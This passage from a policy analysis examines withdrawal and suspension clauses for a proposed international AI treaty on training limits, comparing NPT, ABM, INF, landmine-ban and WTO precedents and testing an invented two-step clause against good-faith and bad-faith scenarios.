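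The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is just starting to build a data center for them. Finke wants the parties to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. He assumes that a run at the limit needs about as much computing power as one American data center contributes to a leading model. The fastest planned schedule for building a site of about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, is 12 months. The fastest that a data center for leading models has actually been built is about four months.

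If a party gives notice of withdrawal on the day construction begins, a four-month notice period ends just as the fastest builder finishes. If the builder needs 12 months, the party is free to respond eight months before construction ends. But if the party learns of the site two months late, the fastest builder will finish two months before the party is free to respond, although the builder would still need time for the training run. Finke notes that construction may become faster and that reliable monitoring of chips would change the calculation.

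Four months' notice is fairly short compared with the treaties in Koremenos and Nau's survey. More importantly, Finke designed the notice period to protect the departing state, not the remaining states as Scher and colleagues did. Under Finke's proposal, a departing state would keep its data centers and could start a larger training run on the day its notice expired. The other states would have four months to negotiate or prepare their own runs. If a leading country left, they would probably leave too.

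How long the notice period should be depends partly on how far behind the outsiders are. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, but that if both countries stopped, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. If the second estimate is right, a treaty that included both countries could require twelve months' notice and still leave members time to respond to an outsider, as long as they noticed it early. The estimate is rough, though, and an outsider that bought or stole a leading model could catch up much sooner.

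### Is a withdrawal clause needed at all?

Finke rates possible conditions for relaxing or ending an agreement on four qualities. He rates withdrawal for extraordinary events high for preserving sovereignty, medium for precedent, and low for both verifiability and accuracy, meaning how well it reflects whether the risks of AI have been dealt with. These ratings are his own judgments, but they fit the history. The American exit from the ABM Treaty, for example, did not show that the danger the treaty addressed had passed, and nobody could verify that the American reasons met the treaty's test for withdrawal.

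The clause does badly by his own criteria, since he considers accuracy the most important of the four. He includes it mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up. He would recommend no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing leading AI systems. He cites as support the disputed exits from the NPT and the ABM Treaty and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships.

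The naval treaty is a weaker example than Finke suggests, because it did have an exit. Any party could end it on two years' notice without giving a reason, though not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. (Finke's appendix also gives the NPT's notice period as six months; Article X requires three.) The treaty is better evidence for a fixed term during which nobody may leave. A five-year AI agreement could work the same way, and the approaching end date would reassure governments that feared being trapped.

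Without a withdrawal clause, a state facing an emergency would have to rely on general treaty law. Finke thinks that an outsider's sudden progress might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. That seems doubtful, because Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators familiar with his argument would have foreseen this one. A clause naming the event would be safer. For example, it could let parties withdraw if a state outside the agreement began building a data center above a stated size, which satellites could help to confirm.

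A fixed term also has drawbacks. Finke warns that AI companies expecting the agreement to end could spend its last years preparing to expand, and that lobbying would concentrate on the renewal decision. His default makes this worse, because the agreement ends unless the parties agree to continue it. One important government could therefore end the limits in the fifth year by withholding its consent, without citing any danger.

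### What leaders have proposed

Neither draft comes from a government, and the public proposals are less specific. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. According to Finke, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored slower development at the World Economic Forum in 2026 but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

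In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let a government block risky training and would require a pause before a much stronger model helped build its successor. Such a law needs no withdrawal clause because the legislature that passed it can repeal it.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the British Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. These subjects do not include the terms on which a government could leave.

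## The cases compared, and what they imply for an AI treaty's clause

The table compares eight uses of these clauses. Iran does not appear in it because it has only threatened to leave the NPT.

| Case | Who judged the reason | Circumstances listed | Notice required and given | What the state kept | What it paid | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's transit limits, 2014–2019 | WTO panel, which accepted it | War or other emergency | No notice period | Its restrictions and its membership | Nothing | Ukraine sued and found other buyers |
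| American steel tariffs, from 2018 | WTO panels, which rejected it | War or other emergency | No notice period | Its tariffs and its membership | Retaliation from some partners | Some bargained, others won rulings that never became binding |
| North Korea and the NPT, 1993 | Three depositaries questioned it | Any extraordinary event related to the treaty | 3 months; stopped one day short | Two closed sites and the option to leave | Nothing | The United States negotiated |
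| North Korea and the NPT, 2003 | Nobody ruled on it | The same | 3 months; claimed to need one day | Reactor, fuel rods and reprocessing plant | Little until UN sanctions in 2006 | The Security Council discussed it and did nothing |
| United States and the ABM Treaty, 2001–2002 | The United States alone | The same | 6 months; given | Freedom to build defenses | Russia dropped START II | Russia objected, then signed a new treaty |
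| United States and the INF Treaty, 2019 | The United States, with NATO support | The same | 6 months; given, but it suspended its duties at once | Its missile technology | Russia was free to deploy more missiles | Russia suspended its duties too |
| Five states and the landmine ban, 2025–2026 | Nobody | None, but a full explanation | 6 months; given | Freedom to buy mines | Expressions of regret | The other parties appealed to them to respect the laws of war |
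| Ukraine and the landmine ban, 2025 | The other parties, who rejected it | None; the treaty has no suspension clause | None provided for; told the UN a day after starting | Its old stockpile and its membership | Formal objections | Six states protested; the parties offered a dialogue |

### What the cases have in common

The stated reason seldom decided the outcome. Lithuania gave a military argument for leaving the landmine ban and Finland gave a three-sentence explanation, but the UN handled both notices the same way. North Korea had a better case for withdrawal in 2003 than in 1993, yet the depositaries formally questioned its reasons only in 1993. According to PBS (2003), it called the 2003 withdrawal an act of "self-defense". WTO panels did base their rulings on the reasons given, but Russia, which won, and the United States, which lost, both kept their restrictions.

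Most states gave the required notice, but this showed little about whether their reasons were good. The United States gave the full six months' notice under the ABM Treaty, though its statement of the events that justified withdrawal was rather weak. Ukraine, which was fighting off an invasion, followed no procedure in the landmine ban.

Formal notice was often not the first warning either. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (Putin, 2001), Putin said that American leaders had repeatedly spoken of leaving and that the step "was not a surprise for us". According to Kerr's chronology, North Korea wrote to the IAEA on December 12, 2002 that it would restart its reactor. By the time it announced its withdrawal 29 days later, it had cut the seals and sent the inspectors home. An AI treaty's protections may begin too late if they begin only when a state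 gives notice.

International review worked only on governments that were willing to accept it. France agreed to let the International Court of Justice hear Djibouti's case, and Russia welcomed a ruling in its favor. The United States kept its steel tariffs after losing. The blog post *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* had predicted in 2019 that the United States probably would not comply, and that litigation might matter little in practice because other countries were already retaliating.

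The capabilities a state had on the day it left a treaty mattered more than any legal test. North Korea had a reactor that could produce enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, according to an American congressional estimate that Kerr cites. The United States had no working missile defense in 2002, so Russia could stay calm. Latvia had destroyed its mines and would have to buy new ones. A leading AI power would be closer to North Korea's position than to Latvia's, because it would leave with its chips, engineers and models, and could begin a larger training run the same day.

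Exits can also spread. Du Preez and Potter feared in 2003 that North Korea's withdrawal might trigger others, but no state has followed it out of the NPT. Under the landmine ban, five states gave notice that they were leaving within eight weeks of each other, the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). They did so despite public pressure, including an appeal that 101 Nobel laureates sent to the convention's president ten days before the first notices (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025). All five border Russia and feared it, whereas most NPT members did not want a bomb. The few countries able to build leading AI systems would watch each other as closely as the five did, and each would fear being the last to leave.

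### Which features would have changed an exit

A closed list of permitted events would have made the most difference to the ABM withdrawal. In its withdrawal note, as published by the Arms Control Association, the United States mentioned the end of the Soviet Union, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and foreign missile programs. Negotiators in 1972 are unlikely to have listed any of these as grounds for leaving. The United States would then have had to seek an amendment or break the treaty openly.

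The items on such a list must be events that outsiders can check. In Russia's START II law, according to the text that the magazine Russian Life published, one of the grounds for leaving the treaty covered both an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and an "infringement" of it. Anyone can observe a withdrawal, but governments can argue for years about whether an infringement has occurred.

Stricter limits on AI are harder for outsiders to check. A gigawatt data center of the kind Finke has in mind is visible from space, but Scher and colleagues would restrict any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, and 16 of those fit in two ordinary servers. A closed list also fails when nobody foresaw the danger. It therefore suits a quick, temporary release better than a state's last-resort exit.

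Good-faith review would need to be far faster than at the WTO, where Ukraine waited two years and seven months and China waited longer. That seems feasible, since the depositaries took 20 days to question North Korea's reasons in 1993. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a party accused of a violation must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Once the Executive Council orders an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council's own ruling and provides for no review of a withdrawing state's reasons.

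A fast review would have helped most against the steel tariffs. A finding within weeks could have given Norway and Switzerland a lawful basis for retaliating while their exporters still had customers. A fast review would have added little in 1993, because the depositaries had already said that North Korea's reasons looked poor and had no agreed way to act on that view.

A duty to show evidence would have mattered most in the INF dispute, which was about a factual question, how far a Russian missile could fly. It would have mattered less for the ABM Treaty, where the disagreement was over how dangerous the spread of missiles was. Governments also neglect paperwork when skipping it has no consequences. Finke notes that by September 2025 only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted the climate plans due that February. An AI treaty should therefore not let a state use the exception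 until it has submitted its evidence.

The record gives little reason to expect much from a mandatory meeting. The Open Skies parties held one, and the United States still left. Advance declarations have done no better. Bunn and Rhinelander recall that the leaders of the Security Council's members declared in 1992 that the spread of nuclear weapons threatened international peace, yet eleven years later the Council made no decision when North Korea withdrew. Still, a meeting takes almost no effort, and with one the landmine ban's members would have learned of Ukraine's suspension before it began.

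Inspections throughout the notice period might have changed the outcome in 2003, when nobody could see what North Korea was doing with its fuel rods. But North Korea had expelled inspectors despite its duty to admit them, and it faced no automatic response. The IAEA's board passed its resolution on January 6, almost two weeks after the last seals were cut. An AI treaty could make interference with monitoring trigger a consequence automatically, so that the other parties need not wait for a notice of withdrawal or a vote. The monitoring is practical. Scher and colleagues quote the IAEA as using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

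A duty to surrender assets would have changed North Korea's exit more than anything else, if anyone could have enforced it. A duty to return only foreign supplies would not have covered the reactor North Korea built itself. That narrower duty would cover much more in AI, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and most countries import theirs. Suppliers also do not need the departing state's cooperation to stop selling it new chips and spare parts.

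A milder form of surrender would be for inspectors to have a departing state rewire its clusters with slow network cables. Scher and colleagues observe that chips connected this way can run existing models but are poorly suited to training new ones. The state's hospitals and businesses would therefore still have working AI. The rewiring would delay a large training run but not prevent it, because the state could restore the fast cables after it left.

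Rebalancing suits trade, where an arbitrator can calculate the value of lost steel sales, but nobody can calculate the compensation for a dangerous model. An AI treaty could still use a narrower version that lets states harmed by an unjustified exception withhold chips and AI services from the state that used it.

A temporary suspension would have given Ukraine a lawful route, since it said it meant to comply again after the war. But two Russian cases show how easily a suspension can become permanent. Finke notes that Russia suspended its participation in New START, alleging American violations, and the treaty has since expired. The decree behind Russia's 2014 food bans had an end date, but Russia extended it in 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2018, according to the WTO panel's report. An end date does not restrain a state that can renew its own suspension.

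The effects of suspending an AI treaty are harder to reverse than those of a tariff. Trade can resume when a tariff lapses, but a model trained during a suspension still exists after the suspension ends. Inspectors can disconnect a cluster, but they cannot be sure of finding every copy of the model.

### A two-step clause

The clause below is an invented example, not a proposal by any government or author. It combines a short suspension with a slow withdrawal, and its numbers are guesses that negotiators would have to test.

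Suspension:

1. A party may ask to suspend the limit on training if a state outside the treaty is building or running a cluster above a stated size, if another party has blocked inspectors or monitoring equipment, or if inspectors have found a training run above the limit. It may not rely on an event that it helped to cause.
2. It gives its evidence to five reviewers, in confidence if necessary. The treaty's technical body draws them by lot from a standing list, leaving out nationals of the state making the claim and the state it accuses. All parties meet within 5 days, and the reviewers report within 21 days on whether the evidence makes the event plausible.
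3. If the reviewers find the event plausible, or miss their deadline, the suspension runs from day 30 to day 120. Only a new finding can extend it, by 90 days at a time.
4. During the suspension, the party may assemble chips and prepare a larger training run with inspectors present. It may start the run only once the reviewers confirm that the other state is able to start one, and its run may be no larger than the other state's could be. If a party keeps inspectors out for 30 days, that counts as confirmation. Every other party gains the same freedom.
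5. If the reviewers find the event implausible, the limit stays in force. If the party then breaks it, the others may cut off its supply of chips and AI services at once.

Withdrawal:

6. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give all parties and the UN Security Council 12 months' notice and describe the events. The reviewers publish an opinion on its reasons within 30 days but cannot block the withdrawal.
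7. The limit and the inspections continue during the notice period, apart from any suspension in force. If the departing state obstructs inspectors, the 12 months stop running until it readmits them.
8. Before leaving, the state must return or disable the chips that other parties supplied under the treaty. Inspectors go on monitoring the clusters it built itself for five years, under a separate agreement that it signed when it joined.

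A state that wants relief within a month must persuade the reviewers, but a state willing to wait a year can decide for itself. The reviewers apply a plausibility test like the one in the Russian transit case, but to one fact at a time.

Drawing reviewers by lot prevents any government from blocking appointments the way the United States did at the WTO's Appellate Body. If the reviewers deadlock, the party gets 90 days to prepare under inspection, and inspectors can still dismantle what it has assembled.

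The separate agreement in paragraph 8 must state its own duration. Kirgis points out that North Korea's safeguards agreement was tied to membership of the NPT.

### One claim under four clauses

Suppose that on January 1 Country N, which is outside the treaty, begins building a cluster above the limit. Country A, a party with large data centers, sees the site in satellite images and acts the same day. By Finke's figures, N needs about four months to finish if it matches the fastest construction so far, or 12 months if it matches the fastest announced plan for a gigawatt site.

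| | NPT-style clause | Finke | MIRI draft | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 (January 1) | A gives 3 months' notice and states its reasons | A gives 4 months' notice | A gives 12 months' notice | A files its evidence and asks for a suspension |
| Day 30 (January 31) | A still has to comply; nobody has to examine its claim | A still has to comply | A has to comply and start moving its chips into approved hands | The reviewers have reported; A may prepare a run under inspection |
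| Day 120 (May 1) | A has been free for a month | A becomes free as the fastest builder finishes | A has fewer chips; N may be ready | If N is ready, A may match it; if not, A needs a new finding to go on preparing |
| Day 365 (January 1) | A is outside, with all its chips | A is outside, with all its chips | A is outside, without large clusters | A is still a party, and may train only if N can |

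The NPT-style clause is the best for A and the worst for the treaty. It frees A on April 1, whether N's building is nearly finished or barely started, and doesn't limit what A may then train. Finke's clause gives the other parties one more month. If N takes the full year, A could finish a much larger model long before N can start, and other members would probably have left to keep up with A, ending the treaty before N's building was finished.

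Under the MIRI draft, A would be foolish to give notice of withdrawal rather than report N. After a report, the Executive Council could request information, and the parties could try sanctions and, as a last resort, force. If sanctions stopped N, the limit would hold and nobody would have to leave, which is the best result any of the four clauses offers. If N had nuclear weapons and ignored the sanctions, A would have no lawful way to keep pace.

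The sample clause lets A prepare from January 31. If N finishes on May 1, A can start training as soon as the reviewers confirm it, perhaps a week or two later. That delay should be tolerable, because Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months and an outsider would presumably be further behind. If N's site is still a shell on May 1, the reviewers can extend A's preparations to July 30 and then to October 28, but A may not train. If N abandons the project, A's permission lapses on the next of these dates and inspectors disconnect what A has assembled.

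This timetable depends on A spotting the site early. If A doesn't notice it until March 2, day 60, its suspension begins on April 1 and it has 30 days to prepare before the fastest builder finishes. A country with large data centers could probably prepare in that time, but a smaller member might not.

### The same claim in bad faith

Now suppose N is building an ordinary data center for shopping and video sites, and A knows it. A wants to train a larger model and needs an excuse.

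Under the NPT-style clause, A sends the same statement and is free of the treaty on April 1. Under Finke's clause, it is free on May 1. Other governments can call the claim false, as they did with North Korea's in 1993, but A can leave even if they are right. Under the MIRI draft, a false claim does not help A withdraw, because A must give up its chips. But A could still use the claim to justify an attack on N, and the Executive Council would review the attack only afterward.

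Under the sample clause, the reviewers check the location against commercial satellite images, the site's power supply and records of chip sales. By January 22 they report that the claim is implausible, so no suspension begins on day 30. A can then comply, break the limit openly or give 12 months' notice. On day 120 inspectors are still at A's data centers and would see preparations for a larger run. If A gave notice on January 22, it would leave a year later without the chips that other parties had supplied. A would have gained nothing by lying, and there would be a public finding against it.

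A half-true claim is harder to deal with. N might be building a cluster slightly above the limit, and A might cite that cluster to justify a training run a hundred times larger. This resembles Russia's transit bans, where the emergency was real but some of the restrictions had little to do with it. A's claim would pass a plausibility test, so the clause relies on the size limit in paragraph 4.

A might also ship chips to a friendly N and then complain about the cluster. Paragraph 1 forbids this, but the reviewers would have to trace the chips. Tracing them would be much easier if the treaty required every advanced chip to be tracked from the factory, as Scher and colleagues propose.

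### Would governments accept such a clause?

Finke warns that a government may refuse to join a treaty it cannot easily leave, or may join and then break it. Evidence from environmental treaties suggests that long notice periods do not necessarily deter states from joining, but those treaties did not restrict a technology that might decide a war. Under the MIRI draft, members may in return keep running existing AI models on monitored chips, while the coalition tries to keep chips away from outsiders. That should appeal to countries that import chips, but much less to the United States or China.

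The closed list, the evidence duty and the meeting withstand this objection because they place little burden on an honest government. A duty to surrender domestically built chips probably does not, so the sample clause omits it. Five years of inspections after withdrawal are doubtful for the same reason, and a great power might insist on removing them.

The United States has explained why it would ignore an adverse finding. Its March 2026 paper, quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, says that no member "would or should be expected to withdraw" a measure it considers necessary for its security. Other powerful states would probably do the same. The sample clause therefore does not depend on A obeying the reviewers. Their finding changes what the other parties may lawfully do, a consequence that was missing after the steel rulings.

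Even so, cutting off chips would be a weak threat against the strongest states. American companies design most of the leading chips, and Taiwan, which manufactures them, relies on the United States for its defense. China is building its own chip industry. Against either country, only the inspectors' early warning and the other great power's freedom to match a larger training run would still be effective. Both depend on the fear of retaliation, which only partly restrained governments under the GATT.

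Secrecy is easier to manage than it first appears. Russia and France both withheld information on security grounds, but a state can reveal where a cluster is without revealing how it found out. The reviewers can then buy their own satellite images. Scher and colleagues point out that IAEA members have already given the agency satellite images and documents, and that such intelligence led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea.

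The clause can therefore keep the evidence duty if the duty is limited to a location, an approximate size and a date. A state that will not give even these should lose the right to suspend quickly but keep the right to withdraw on 12 months' notice. This is a weaker form of Michael Hahn's suggestion that a state refusing all information could forfeit the GATT exception. The duty works less well for a small hidden cluster, where the only evidence may come from an informant whom the reviewers' questions could expose.

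The last objection is that a long notice period keeps a state in the treaty even when it has an honest reason to leave. The landmine ban's wartime bar on withdrawal left Ukraine with no lawful way out, and Ukraine suspended the treaty anyway. A 12-month notice period is defensible only if the treaty also offers faster relief, which the clause provides by allowing suspension for the events on its list.

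It supplies nothing for the rest. Better training methods could let N build a dangerous model on a cluster too small to count, and A would then have to wait a year while N went ahead. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties could release A sooner only if they all agreed. The treaty could instead let two thirds of them add an event to the list within 30 days. That would be easier to use, though A would have to win the votes of other governments when it had most reason to distrust them.
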